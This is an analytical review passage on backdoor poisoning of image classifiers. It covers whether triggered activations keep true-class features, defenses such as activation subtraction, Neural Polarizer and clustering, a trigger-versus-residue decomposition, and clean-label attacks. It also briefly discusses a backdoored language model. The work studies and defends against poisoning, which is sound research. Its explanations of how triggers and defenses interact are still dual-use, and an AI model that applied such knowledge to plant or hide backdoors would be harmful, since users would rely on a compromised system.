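The input-aware attack gave the highest scores. Like Ma and colleagues' dynamic backdoors, it trains the network partly on correctly labeled images with triggers, so the result fits the view that the training labels determine how much information about the true class a network keeps. But the kind of trigger evidently matters too, because WaNet's training also includes warped images with correct labels, and its networks scored lower than those with an ordinary patch.

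The two Blind networks on CIFAR-10 scored below 11%. An appendix to *Kill it with FIRE* reports that, with this attack, the 18-layer network assigns even the average clean activation to the target class, which may help explain the low scores. If triggered images had lost most of their class features, subtraction would leave all their activations near that average, and the network would again classify them as the target. The same could happen if the class features had become too weak to move an image out of the target's region, so a score near zero doesn't prove that they were gone.

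### Why failure doesn't prove erasure

Subtraction can fail to recover the true class from a layer whose activations contain it. In the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network with the input-aware backdoor, it recovered 2.7%, 4.2%, 8.8%, 22.4% and 88.1% of true labels at the five depths, from first to last. Each layer computes its activation from the previous layer's, so it can't add information about the picture. The early activations must therefore have contained the true class too. Subtraction presumably failed there because each picture had its own trigger, and the average change described none of them well. The different triggers produced a similar shift only deeper in the network.

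FTrojan shows the opposite pattern, with recovery falling from 93.5% after the first convolution to 38.9% after the last block on the same architecture and data. *Kill it with FIRE* attributes such declines to later layers discarding image content. That may be right, but recovery would also fall if the content survived and the trigger's effect varied more between images in later layers.

A trigger can also shift the activations of different images by different distances along the same direction. To account for this, the paper tests a variant that removes an activation's entire displacement from the clean average along the estimated trigger direction. On CIFAR-10, this improved accuracy for BadNets, Blended and FTrojan, which suggests that unequal shifts caused some of the earlier errors. It could reduce accuracy for the input-aware attack and WaNet. Removing the entire displacement also removes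 any class information along that direction.

At the penultimate layer the test has a further limitation. Only the linear layer remains, so the corrected scores are

$$W^\top\big(h(x+\delta)-\bar d\big)+b = \big(W^\top h(x+\delta)+b\big) - W^\top\bar d$$

Subtraction just shifts each class's score by a fixed amount, so it can recover the true class only from the nine or so directions that affect the differences between the ten scores. A network could keep stop-sign features intact in all the other directions, and subtraction would still fail to recover the class.

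### How the average shift changes the scores

Two other papers examine the average shift. Abad and colleagues compute the difference between the average triggered activation and the average clean one, scale it to length 1, and multiply it by the last layer's weights. The result is a large positive number for the target class and small numbers for all the others. The trigger seems to work mainly by raising the target's score, with little change to the other classes' scores.

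If the trigger outweighed the features of the true class but left most of them intact in every image, the class with the second-highest score would usually be the true one. Subtracting the trigger's shift just before the last layer would lower the target's score and make the second-highest class the prediction. The patch results in *Kill it with FIRE* fit this account reasonably well, since subtraction after the last block recovered the true label for 74% to 84% of images.

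But an average over many classes can hide a large drop in the true class's score. Suppose a clean image scores 6 for its own class and 0 for every other, and the trigger raises the target's score by 3 and lowers the score of the image's own class by 9. A dog image with the trigger then scores −3 for "dog", 3 for the target and 0 for everything else. If there are nine equally common source classes, only one image in nine belongs to each, so the average shift is −1 for each source class and +3 for the target, much like the pattern that Abad and colleagues found.

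Subtracting this shift gives the dog a score of −2 for "dog", 0 for the target and 1 for each of the other eight classes. The network now misclassifies every such image, although the true class is still identifiable because it has the lowest score. High recovery rates make this kind of suppression unlikely for most images with a patch. It remains possible for attacks with low recovery rates, and averaging the shift separately for each source class would reveal it.

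Iwahana and colleagues also treat the trigger as one vector added to every penultimate activation, and they estimate it without having the trigger. For each class $k$, they look for the shortest vector $s_k$ that would make the network assign every clean input to that class:

$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\lVert s_k\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top\big(h(x_i)+s_k\big)\ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\ne k$$

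The constraint omits the constants $b_k$. The class that needs an unusually short vector is probably the target, because backdoor training has moved its boundary toward the clean data.

The solution is a combination of the differences $w_k-w_j$, so it lies entirely in the directions that affect the scores. Even so, Iwahana and colleagues found that for a backdoored ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it closely resembled the trigger's actual average effect, neuron by neuron. Much of the average trigger component in that network therefore seems to lie in the few directions that decide the label. The remaining directions could hold a source residue that the trigger barely changes, but the comparison doesn't show whether they do.

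The subtraction test indicates how well a single vector approximates the trigger. If the approximation were exact, every network would return to its clean accuracy. After the last block, accuracy fell short of that by amounts ranging from 3 points for the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10 to 88 points for FTrojan on GTSRB. For many attacks, the trigger component evidently depends on the picture.

### Training a filter

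A defender can also train a small layer to remove the trigger. *Neural Polarizer* (2023) inserts one into a backdoored network and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The layer is a linear transformation that mixes the features at each position in the image and rescales the result. It is meant to filter out trigger features and preserve the others, so that the network classifies a triggered image as its true class. The method assumes that an activation contains both kinds of feature and that a linear map can separate them.

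*Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the method. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so the training procedure makes a substitute for it. It alters clean images slightly until the network leans toward a wrong class, then trains the layer so that the network classifies both the altered and unaltered images correctly. The newer versions also give the layer the network's original prediction, because in a successful attack that is the target class. Using 5% of the clean training data, one version reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 to 0.46%, with 91.8% accuracy on clean images.

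That is a good result for a defense, but a low attack success rate means only that the network no longer assigns triggered images to the target class. A stickered stop sign that the network now labels "yield" counts as a success for the defense. The same problem affects Zhu and colleagues' detector, which flags an image if adding the layer changes its predicted label. It caught 99.7% of triggered images across eight attacks, but the new label wasn't necessarily the true one, and they don't report in their main results how often it was.

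Zhu and colleagues also prove that a suitable linear filter exists for each class in a simplified setting. The proof assumes that different images always have different features, which they take to mean that the trigger hasn't completely overwritten a poisoned image's features. That assumes part of what is in question here. The assumption is also weaker than the claim that the true class survives, because two triggered images could have different activations just because their backgrounds differ. The theorem shows only that the filter removes the correlation between the prediction and whether an image is poisoned.

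The position of the filter layer also matters. In their 18-layer network, Zhu and colleagues place it before the last convolution in the newer versions and before the second-to-last in the original, so it works on activations that the network then uses to compute the penultimate ones. They found that the defense performed better in deeper layers, whereas subtraction often worked best in early ones. These findings are compatible because changing an early layer can disturb everything after it, and a trained filter makes a more complicated change than subtraction, which is a fixed shift.

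### What a linear probe would add

A linear probe would test the penultimate activation more directly. The experimenter records the activations of many triggered images, trains a new linear classifier to predict their true classes, and tests it on other triggered images. Unlike subtraction, the probe can use every direction in the activation. It would correctly classify the suppressed dogs in the invented example, since it could learn that a very low "dog" score indicates a dog.

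Yang, Steinhardt and Hu recovered the original CIFAR-10 classes from a network trained on merged labels, but their network had no trigger. In a backdoored network, it would be useful to train one probe on clean activations and another on triggered ones, then test both on triggered images. If the probe trained on clean activations worked, the network would be encoding the true class similarly with and without the trigger. If only the other probe worked, the network would still be encoding the true class, but differently. Testing on the same images without the trigger would give an upper limit for both probes.

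Even an accurate probe wouldn't show how large a trace of the true class remains in the activation. A small but consistent difference is enough for a probe to tell stop signs with the sticker from yield signs with the sticker, however far the sticker has moved the activations of both.

### From the first layers to the last

The gap between clean and triggered inputs also changes with depth, but it doesn't necessarily track how well the true class can be recovered. *Kill it with FIRE* reports that Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2024) found the gap can be largest at a critical layer before the final one, and that a backdoor's effects are most distinctive in the second half of the network. Subtraction worked best at much earlier layers for attacks such as BadNets and Blended. These results are compatible because a large gap shows that the trigger has a strong effect, but subtraction works only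 if that effect is uniform.

All-to-all attacks separate the two questions completely. The training label is usually the class after the true one, which the network can't work out from the trigger alone. Whenever the attack succeeds, anyone who knows that the trigger is present can tell the true class from the prediction. In the network that Zhu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 74.4% of triggered images before any defense, so the penultimate activations of those images must have contained information about their true class.

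*FLARE* gives further evidence that networks rely on the object in these attacks. It applies Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, to ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. With an ordinary patch attack, the highlighted area was small and centered on the trigger. With the all-to-all version, it moved to the rest of the image and was larger than for clean images. The network also learned the all-to-all attack more slowly than the ordinary one, as we would expect if it had to combine the trigger with the object.

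Yet in the all-to-all patch attack, the gap between poisoned and clean images faded in the deeper layers. An activation can therefore contain information about the true class without making the poisoned images easy to find. For example, a triggered 5 labeled "6" might end up among the genuine 6s. Its activation would then depend on its true class only because that class determined which group it joined, and it need not retain any feature specific to 5s.

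*FLARE*'s defense uses this change with depth. It collects unusually large or small responses from all the hidden layers, then drops the last few layers until the clean images stay together in one stable group, since they tend to split by class in the deeper layers. It then divides the whole training set into two clusters and treats the more stable one as poison. In an all-to-all attack, the poisoned images come from every class and carry every label. If they still form one cluster, the shared trigger explains this better than any source class does, although selecting extreme responses makes the trigger more prominent from the start.

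Mo and colleagues observed that activations drift toward the target class from layer to layer, but some trace of the true class could still remain in the last hidden layer. The largest differences between activations determine which class an image lies among, whereas a probe can use a small difference if it is consistent. A stop sign with a sticker on it could have only speed-limit signs for neighbors in that layer and still differ from them in a way that identifies it as a stop sign.

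## How to divide the separation between trigger and true class

A stickered stop sign differs from a clean speed-limit sign in two ways: it has a sticker, and the sign underneath is a different one. Comparing only those two groups gives the combined effect of both changes. To separate them, an experimenter also has to run stickered speed-limit signs through the same poisoned network. Clean stop signs complete the comparison. Let each symbol stand for a group's average penultimate activation:

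| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Target class (speed-limit signs) | $T_0$ | $T_1$ |
| Source class (stop signs) | $S_0$ | $S_1$ |

The gap between triggered source inputs and clean target inputs then splits into two parts:

$$S_1 - T_0 = (T_1 - T_0) + (S_1 - T_1)$$

The trigger term, $T_1 - T_0$, is the effect of adding the sticker to a speed-limit sign. The residue term, $S_1 - T_1$, is the effect of replacing the speed-limit sign with a stop sign while the sticker stays on. The two terms add up to $S_1 - T_0$ for any network because $T_1$ cancels.

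All four groups should consist of images the network hasn't trained on. Dirty-label poisoning puts stickered stop signs in the training set but normally no stickered speed-limit signs. Comparing stop signs from the training set with new speed-limit signs would therefore mix the effect of the true class with the effect of having trained on those images. Adding stickered speed-limit signs to the training set would remove that difference, but it would produce a different network.

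The sticker may also hide part of the sign. If it covers a digit, the trigger term includes the loss of that digit, which has nothing to do with the backdoor. Running the same pictures through a clean network shows how large this effect is. *UNIT* (2024) describes a similar control, comparing the activations of 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered samples. The two distributions were indistinguishable in a clean network but far apart in backdoored networks, where certain neurons responded much more strongly to the triggered samples. Poisoned training, not the patch alone, must have produced that shift. But the comparison pools the samples, so it doesn't show what the true class contributes.

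### A worked example

In this invented example, activations have only two dimensions, a class axis and a trigger axis. Clean speed-limit signs average (4, 0), stickered speed-limit signs (4, 3), and stickered stop signs (3, 3). The gap between stickered stop signs and clean speed-limit signs is (−1, 3), which is the sum of the trigger term, (0, 3), and the residue term, (−1, 0). The squared length of the gap is 10, of which the trigger contributes 9 and the residue 1, so by this measure the residue accounts for 10% of the separation.

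If pictures within a class have a variance of 0.25 along the class axis and 2.25 along the trigger axis, dividing each squared difference by the variance along its axis gives 1/0.25 = 4 for the residue and 9/2.25 = 4 for the trigger. The residue's share is now 50%, although the activations are the same.

Squared distance measures how far the activations have moved, while the scaled version measures how easily a detector that knows the ordinary variation could tell the groups apart. SCAn's test statistic is a scaled measure. The spectral signature uses unscaled distances, so a small residue along a direction with little ordinary variation would contribute little to it.

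Unscaled distance also depends on the scale at which the network stores each feature. In a simple ReLU network, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves every prediction unchanged. Doing this to the class axis would change the gap to (−2, 3) and raise the residue's unscaled share from 10% to 4/13, or 31%. The variance along that axis would rise to 1, so the scaled share would remain 50%. In practice, training penalties on large weights limit this freedom, but they don't make the original scale especially meaningful.

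The weakness of the scaled measure is that it can exaggerate tiny differences. A residue of 0.1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 contributes 100, far more than everything else in the example, even though the trigger has moved the activation 30 times as far. The measure also requires a good estimate of the variation in every direction, which takes many images when there are hundreds of neurons. An experimenter should probably report both numbers, since a percentage means little unless readers know which measure produced it.

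### When the trigger's effect depends on the picture

One can also go from clean speed-limit signs to stickered stop signs by changing the sign first and adding the sticker afterward:

$$S_1 - T_0 = (S_0 - T_0) + (S_1 - S_0)$$

Here the trigger's effect is measured on stop signs, and the effect of the class on clean pictures. The two orders give the same split only if the sticker has the same average effect on both classes. The difference between those effects is the interaction:

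$$I = (S_1 - S_0) - (T_1 - T_0)$$

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) writes a triggered activation as the clean activation plus a perturbation $\delta$. If $\delta$ is the same for every class, the interaction is zero and the order doesn't matter. But the sticker has to change the activation more on a stop sign, which it must move out of its own class, than on a speed-limit sign, which the network already classifies as the attacker wants.

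Suppose that clean stop signs in the worked example average (−4, 0). The class difference without the sticker is (−8, 0), and adding the sticker to a stop sign changes its activation by (7, 3). These two terms still add up to (−1, 3), but their squared lengths are 64 and 58, each far larger than the gap's total of 10, because most of the sticker's effect cancels the class difference. To get shares that sum to 100%, one can count only the part of each term that points along the gap $g$:

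$$\text{share of } r = \frac{r^\top g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

The share is 10% with $r = (-1, 0)$, the residue in the original order, and 80% with $r = (-8, 0)$, the class difference between clean pictures. Both figures come from the same four groups and unscaled distances.

The two orders are consistent, because the sticker removes seven-eighths of the difference that class makes to clean pictures. The source residue is by definition part of a poisoned input's activation, so $S_1 - T_1$ is the right term for it. Reporting the interaction separately is more informative than the common practice of averaging the two orders, which would give 45%, a figure that describes neither clean nor stickered pictures.

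Some evidence suggests that the interaction is substantial in real networks. The subtraction test implied that for many attacks the trigger's effect varies between pictures. In a poisoned language model examined in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, one feature's average activation on source-class inputs fell from 13.0 to 0.0 when the trigger was added. If that feature is normally inactive on target-class inputs, the trigger can't reduce it there, so measuring the trigger's effect only on those inputs would miss the suppression.

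The same study explicitly calculates an interaction, but between the trigger and the poisoned weights. It measures how far the two move the target label's score relative to the source label's, separately and together. With a phrase as the trigger, the total shift was 18.7. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 in a clean model, and the poisoned weights alone accounted for almost nothing on clean inputs. The remaining 18.2 was the interaction, which required both. Across three dirty-label attacks, the interaction made up 86.6% to 97.0% of the shift.

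Those percentages show that the trigger has little effect in a model without the backdoor, which is close to what "backdoor" means. They don't measure the trigger's share of the gap, because every input came from the source class and the calculation has no term for the true class. Combining the calculation with the comparison of stop signs and speed-limit signs would require eight groups, four in a clean model and four in a poisoned one.

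A trigger made from the target class's own features could produce an especially strong interaction. Yang and colleagues built one for CIFAR-10, with "dog" as the target, by blending random pieces of a dog's face into pictures of other animals and objects. The cosine similarity between triggered pictures and clean dogs was 0.40 with a faint blend and 0.64 with the strongest, compared with 0.67 between clean dogs. The trigger seems to have given other pictures most of the features of a dog. Adding the same piece of face to a real dog might change very little, so the trigger term $T_1 - T_0$ could be small even though the trigger accounts for nearly everything that happens to a picture of a truck.

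### One source class or several

If all the poisoned pictures are of stop signs, they share a source class as well as the sticker. The remaining stop-sign features then shift the whole group's activations in one direction, just as the trigger does, and the poisoned group alone is not enough to distinguish the two shifts.

When poison comes from several classes, their residues can cancel in the group's average and widen the group instead. The worked example could have a third axis, with stickered stop signs at +1, stickered yield signs at −1, and speed-limit signs at 0. With equal numbers of stickered stop and yield signs, the poisoned group's average is (3, 3, 0), which has no residue on the third axis. If each kind of stickered sign has a variance of 0.25 along that axis, the poisoned group has a variance of 1.25.

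In general, let $r_s$ be the residue of source class $s$, $p_s$ that class's share of the poison, and $\bar r$ the weighted average of the residues. If every source class has the same internal covariance $\Sigma$, the covariance of the poisoned group is

$$\Sigma_{\text{poison}} = \Sigma + \sum_s p_s (r_s - \bar r)(r_s - \bar r)^\top$$

The average residue $\bar r$ shifts the group of poisoned inputs, and the differences between source classes spread it out. In the example, a calculation based only on group averages would again put the residue at 10% of the unscaled gap. Calculating the gap separately for each source class gives a squared distance of 11, of which the residue accounts for 2, or 18%. An experiment with ten source classes could therefore report a tiny residue because it averaged the poisoned activations across classes before measuring.

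This affects how to read the defense in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023). In the paper's dirty-label attacks, the poisoned images come from every class except the target. The defense divides each class into clusters, and the number of clusters depends on the data. It subtracts the average activation of a few trusted clean images from each cluster's average activation, then adds the difference to the activations of clean images from other classes. If the model then assigns a large share of those images to the cluster's class, the defense treats the cluster as poisoned.

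If one cluster contains all the poisoned inputs, its vector is the full gap, $S_1 - T_0$, averaged over many source classes. The features that distinguish one source class from another largely cancel, leaving the trigger component and the features the source classes share. If the residues are large enough to split the poisoned inputs into separate clusters, each cluster's vector keeps the features of its own source class.

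The vector's direction matters more here than its length. Its residue part runs from speed-limit features toward those of other signs, so adding it to a yield sign's activations should, if anything, lower the speed-limit score. When the model nevertheless classifies the yield sign as a speed limit, the trigger part is the likely reason. Guo and colleagues report that their defense outperformed earlier ones in all the settings they tested, which is reasonably good evidence that the vector contains a trigger component that works on other classes' activations, but doesn't limit how large the residue could be.

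*Kill it with FIRE* describes a related estimate for defenders who don't have clean and triggered versions of the same images. It subtracts the average activation of a set of clean images from that of a set of poisoned ones. This isolates the trigger's average effect only if both sets contain the true classes in the same proportions. If the poisoned images are all stop signs and the clean set covers every kind of sign, the estimated trigger direction will include stop-sign features. The paper also describes an estimate that avoids this problem by slightly distorting each poisoned image and measuring how its activation changes, so that each image is compared with itself. This works if distortion damages trigger features much more than class features, which may not be true for some triggers.

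Poison from many classes can look like a single group even when some true-class residue survives. *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (2023) plots the activations of 2,500 samples from attacked speech-recognition networks. Clean samples formed separate clusters by class, while poisoned samples clustered together whatever their true labels. The paper concludes that the networks learned features of the trigger and ignored the benign ones. The plot doesn't show that the networks ignored the differences between source classes, but it suggests that those differences had become small next to the classes' shared shift, much like the partial overlap that Tang and colleagues found with two source classes. In the worked example, source classes at +1 and −1 could easily look like one cluster beside a gap of more than 3, especially in a t-SNE plot.

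The experimenter could make this observation more precise, without using stickered speed-limit signs, by measuring the distance between stickered stop signs and stickered yield signs and dividing it by the distance between clean stop signs and clean yield signs in the same network. A ratio near 1 would mean that the sticker leaves the difference between those classes intact, and a ratio near 0 would mean that it removes almost all of it. But the ratio doesn't measure anything that stop signs and yield signs share and speed-limit signs lack. In the worked example, it would capture the third axis but miss the class axis, which accounts for half of the squared residue.

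### Which groups researchers have measured

Dirty-label experiments usually don't include stickered speed-limit signs, probably because these signs already have the target label and researchers commonly leave out target-class images when they measure an attack's success. The omission makes sense for evaluating an attack, but this group is needed to separate the trigger from the true class.

Chen and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and Tran and colleagues do not include that group in their comparisons. They compare triggered source inputs with clean target inputs, and one of Chen and colleagues' plots also includes clean source inputs.

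Tran and colleagues also used eight pairs of source and target classes, including cats labeled as dogs and cars labeled as dogs. If true-class features accounted for most of the separation, triggered cars should lie farther from clean dogs than triggered cats do, since cats look more like dogs. However, they randomized the trigger's shape, position and color for each pair, so any such difference could come from the trigger. They also published no distances for either pair. Repeating the two attacks with the same trigger would be an easy partial test.

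Yang and colleagues come closest to the full comparison, covering three of the four groups. For seven attacks on CIFAR-10, their table gives each group's cosine similarity to clean images of the target class, computed only on the features most characteristic of that class. The figures for triggered images come from a late convolutional layer. Those for clean source images appear to come from the same layer, since the target-class baselines are identical.

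| Attack | Clean source images | Triggered source images | Clean target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Chessboard pattern | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Single pixel | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Blended patch | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| WaNet | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Input-aware | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Bpp | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

With the input-aware and Bpp attacks, adding the trigger made source images much more similar to the target class. With the other five attacks, the similarity stayed about the same or fell. Those five triggers evidently change the label without supplying the target's usual features, which is consistent with the network learning a separate detector for the trigger and with the source class's features staying in place. Because the attacks differ in this way, there is probably no single percentage that applies to backdoors in general.

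The drop in cosine similarity from 0.39 to 0.32 for the BadNets patch could occur even if the images kept all the features they shared with the target. Adding a component in an unrelated direction lengthens the activation vector, so the shared features make up a smaller part of it and the similarity falls. A trigger component about 0.7 times as long as the clean activation, and orthogonal to both it and the target's features, would produce the whole drop. The similarities aren't enough to determine whether this happened or whether some of the source's own features also changed.

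Measuring the similarity between triggered and clean target images for each attack would also help a good deal. If it were about 0.54 for the BadNets patch, close to the 0.56 between clean target images, the patch would have little effect on that similarity, and most of the difference between 0.56 and 0.32 would have to come from the true class. If it were about 0.34, the patch alone would account for most of the difference. Distances between group averages would still be better, because similarities don't add up the way the terms of the gap do.

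A plot in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) draws on all four groups, though for a model that learns to represent images without labels. It combines 500 clean images from ten categories, including the target category, Rottweilers, with 50 triggered images chosen at random from the same categories. The triggered images lay near the clean Rottweilers in the backdoored model and were scattered almost uniformly in a clean one. But only about five of the 50 would be Rottweilers, and readers can't identify them because all the triggered images have the same symbol. The plot also uses t-SNE, so its distances would not be usable even if the Rottweilers were marked.

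No published study of a dirty-label classifier appears to have measured all four groups, so the source residue's share of the gap is unknown. Measuring it should take little compute, because anyone with a backdoored classifier and its trigger can add the trigger to held-out images of the target class and record the activations without training another network.

In small samples, squared distances between averages are biased upward, because random variation makes any two sample averages differ. With 512 neurons that each have a variance of 1 and are measured on 100 images per group, two groups with identical true averages would show a squared distance of about 10 on average, as much as the entire gap in the worked example. The bias is smaller for the trigger term, which compares the same speed-limit signs with and without the sticker, so much of the variation between pictures cancels. The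 residue term compares different pictures and keeps all of that variation, so without a correction the experiment would tend to overstate the residue. One remedy is to divide the images into two halves, estimate the residue separately in each, and take the inner product of the two estimates, which on average equals the true squared length of the residue.

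## Clean-label poisoning with a visible trigger

A clean-label training set contains the stickered speed-limit signs that dirty-label experiments usually leave out. If the attacker adds only the trigger, the gap between poisoned and clean training pictures is the trigger term, $T_1 - T_0$, with no source residue. If the attacker also alters the pictures in other ways, the gap can include the effect of those changes.

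Measuring this gap doesn't replace the missing measurement for a dirty-label network, because the two networks learn from different data and their responses to the sticker may differ greatly in strength. The result also doesn't apply to triggered test inputs, which still come from other classes and whose activations may differ from those of clean speed-limit signs in a different direction.

A trigger is "visible" here if every poisoned training picture contains the trigger itself, however faint. Two attacks of this kind need separate treatment because the attack by Barni and colleagues, usually called SIG, only adds a pattern, while label-consistent poisoning also weakens the features that show what the picture is.

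### Why the network may ignore the trigger

The gradient that explained the strong trigger in dirty-label poisoning also explains its weakness here. For an input with label $t$, the direction that reduces the loss fastest is

$$w_t - \sum_k p_k w_k = \sum_{k\neq t} p_k\,(w_t - w_k)$$

The weights on the right add up to $1-p_t$. They total 0.99 if the network gives a stickered stop sign a 1% chance of being a speed-limit sign, and 0.01 for a stickered speed-limit sign that it recognizes with 99% confidence. The sticker can still gain influence early in training, before the network has learned to recognize speed-limit signs, but it gains little more after that.

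Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, compared backdoor attacks using mislabeled and correctly labeled images on CIFAR-10. About 75 mislabeled images with the trigger were enough for a very successful attack. When they put the same trigger only on correctly labeled images of the target class, the success rate exceeded 50% for just one of the ten classes, even with 1,250 poisoned images, a quarter of the target class.

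*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) supports the same conclusion. It compares mislabeled and correctly labeled poison, using a different patch for each class. On CIFAR-10, the patches worked on more than 80% of test images when 1% of the training data was mislabeled poison. With correct labels, the success rate was 10.8% at 10% poison and 23.5% at 50%. The result depends on the data, however. On photographs of house numbers, correctly labeled poison reached 86.7% at 50% poison.

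SIG works without changing labels, but Barni and colleagues estimate that it needs about ten times as large a share of poison as attacks that change them. On handwritten digits, they added a faint brightness gradient to part of one class, and how well the network learned this trigger varied a good deal between classes. With 20% of the class poisoned, the network assigned 77% of triggered digits to the target when the target was 2, but only 23% when it was 4. Poisoning 30% raised the figure for 4 to 67%.

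### Weakening the picture's own features

Turner and colleagues reasoned that the network would rely on the trigger if the pictures were hard to classify without it, so they altered the target-class pictures before adding the trigger. They blended some partway toward a picture of another class. They changed others slightly so that a separate classifier would be likely to misclassify them. They kept the alterations mild enough that every image they inspected still looked like its label. With 75 poisoned images of the second kind, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for half of the classes.

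Adversarially perturbed images generally worked better than blended ones, especially when the alterations were large. Turner and colleagues suggest that this is because the blends look blurry and have few clear features of any class, so the model can label them correctly with only a weak response to the trigger. The perturbed images contain features of a wrong class, so the response to the trigger has to be strong enough to outweigh them.

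The table illustrates the difference with invented scores, each equal to the speed-limit score minus the stop score. Suppose training continues until every poisoned picture reaches +6. For the last column, suppose also that the sticker adds the same amount to the score of a new stop sign, whose own features contribute −6.

| Poisoned training picture | Score without the sticker | Sticker must add | Stickered stop sign at test |
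|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speed-limit sign | +6 | 0 | −6 |
| Speed-limit sign with few clear features | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Speed-limit sign with some stop-sign features | −3 | 9 | +3 |
| Stop sign labeled "speed limit" | −6 | 12 | +6 |

On this account, weakening a picture's features makes the trigger useful to learn and also enlarges the trigger component. If the weakening brings in features of another class, that component has to grow further, and the poisoned pictures should become easier to separate from clean ones. Of the three attacks, SIG should produce the smallest gap between poisoned and clean pictures, unless its network learns a stronger response to the pattern than it needs to fit the labels.

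Turner and colleagues added random noise to pictures of dogs before adding the trigger, so the noise didn't hide the trigger. A little noise made the attack more effective, but a lot made it less effective. This fits the idea that the trigger becomes strong when it appears alongside recognizable features it must overcome, and stays weak when there are none. But the evidence consists only of attack success rates, and heavy noise could also have weakened the attack by making the training pictures so unlike ordinary test pictures that the network's response to the trigger didn't transfer.

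### Whether the weakening brings in other classes

The blended pictures contain some content of another class by construction, although blurring may leave little that the network can recognize. It is harder to tell whether the other pictures contain features of another class, because the changes can be invisible to people, and a feature that fools one classifier may not affect another.

Turner and colleagues tracked the loss on 300 poisoned pictures of cars during training. With the trigger, the loss was similar to that on clean pictures and often much lower. Without the trigger, it stayed high until the end of training, and the network misclassified the pictures despite its good accuracy on ordinary test images. Losing car features could contribute to these errors, but the altered pictures probably also produced features in the attacked network that favor the wrong class.

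This is also a paired comparison, with and without the trigger, on pictures that the network had trained on. It shows that the trigger had a large effect on the scores. Turner and colleagues conclude that the network relied heavily on the trigger, which seems right, but the loss doesn't measure how far the pictures' activations moved in directions that don't affect the scores.

A gap in a label-consistent training set therefore has more than one possible cause. Let $A_0$ be the average activation of the altered target-class pictures before the attacker adds the trigger, and $A_1$ the average with the trigger. Then

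$$A_1 - T_0 = (A_1 - A_0) + (A_0 - T_0)$$

The first term is the effect of the trigger on the altered pictures. The second is the effect of the alteration, including the loss of target features and the addition of features from other classes. SIG has no second term, so it is the cleaner test.

The second term could be small even when the alteration matters. Making a picture hard to classify doesn't require pushing it toward a particular wrong class, so one car might gain features of a truck and another features of a ship. These features would partly cancel in the average and spread out the poisoned group, much as residues from several source classes do in dirty-label poisoning. Measuring the alteration separately for each picture would avoid this problem.

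In an extreme case, the network can learn the trigger in place of the target class's features. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every training image of a class, the network misclassified the entire class without the trigger, because the training set contained no unaltered examples of it and the trigger predicted the label perfectly. Barni and colleagues warn of the same danger with SIG, since the attacker wants the pattern to be sufficient for the target label but not necessary.

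### What the test pictures add

Triggered test pictures do come from other classes, and their success rates suggest that their own features resist the trigger. Turner and colleagues trained networks with a faint version of the trigger and tested them with both the faint version and the fully visible one. For every target class where the faint trigger worked on more than 20% of test pictures, the visible one worked on essentially all of them. With a danger sign as the target, Barni and colleagues raised the average success rate from 26% to 78% by strengthening the pattern at test time. (That average covers only the seven classes that were easiest to attack.)

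The network was the same at each trigger strength, so the pictures that initially resisted the trigger must have contained something that a stronger one could overcome. Features of their true class are the obvious candidate. Such features would also explain why other speed-limit signs were usually the easiest to get misclassified as 50 km/h signs, since they already resemble them. But the network may instead have failed to detect the faint pattern in some pictures, for instance those with a busy background. Neither attack therefore measures source residue at test time, though the results of both are consistent with a good deal of it surviving.

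### Comparing the gaps

Researchers compared dirty-label and clean-label poisoning by training 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10. The dirty-label attacks used a BadNets patch or a blended picture, and the clean-label attacks were SIG and label-consistent poisoning. After two passes through the data, the researchers rotated and shifted each training picture and measured how far its activation moved. Activations of dirty-label poison moved much farther than those of clean pictures. Activations of clean-label poison moved about as far as those of clean pictures, so the test couldn't detect it.

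The researchers explain this by how far the pictures move when the rotation spoils the trigger. A mislabeled picture leaves the poisoned cluster and moves toward the distant cluster of its true class. A correctly labeled one also moves toward its true class, but that is the target class, whose clean pictures are right beside the poisoned ones. The squared distance between the average activations of clean-label poison and clean target-class pictures was 0.25. Training the network further to push the poison away from the clean groups raised it to 17.19, and the rotation test then separated the two kinds of picture well. A version of this training that didn't require knowing which pictures were poisoned raised it to 4.96, which was also enough for the test to separate them.

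These numbers suggest that the original gap was small, but they are hard to compare with results from other experiments because a squared distance depends on the scale of the network's activations, which the further training could have changed. A better comparison would be with the corresponding distance in a dirty-label network, ideally with each distance divided by the scatter of the clean pictures. The measurement was also made early in training, when the trigger may still have little effect because the network hardly needs it to fit the labels.

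The rotation test shows that the network can still recognize a picture's true class once the trigger fails. It doesn't measure the source residue, because a stop sign with a spoiled sticker looks to the network much like any other stop sign. Its activation should therefore move toward those of the stop signs whether or not it contained stop-sign features while the sticker was intact. The result is good evidence that dirty-label and clean-label poison differ, but it doesn't show that residue caused the difference in the original gap.

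The amount of poison also differed. At a nominal rate of 10%, the dirty-label attacks poisoned 4,500 pictures (10% of those outside the target class), while the clean-label attacks poisoned 500 (10% of those inside it). Poison then makes up 47% of the pictures with the target label in the dirty-label attacks and 10% in the clean-label attacks. In the covariance formula behind the spectral signature, a gap between the poisoned and clean groups adds variance in proportion to $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned fraction. This factor is 0.249 at 47% and 0.09 at 10%, so the same gap would add 2.8 times as much variance under dirty-label poisoning. With more poisoned examples, the network may also learn a stronger response to the trigger.

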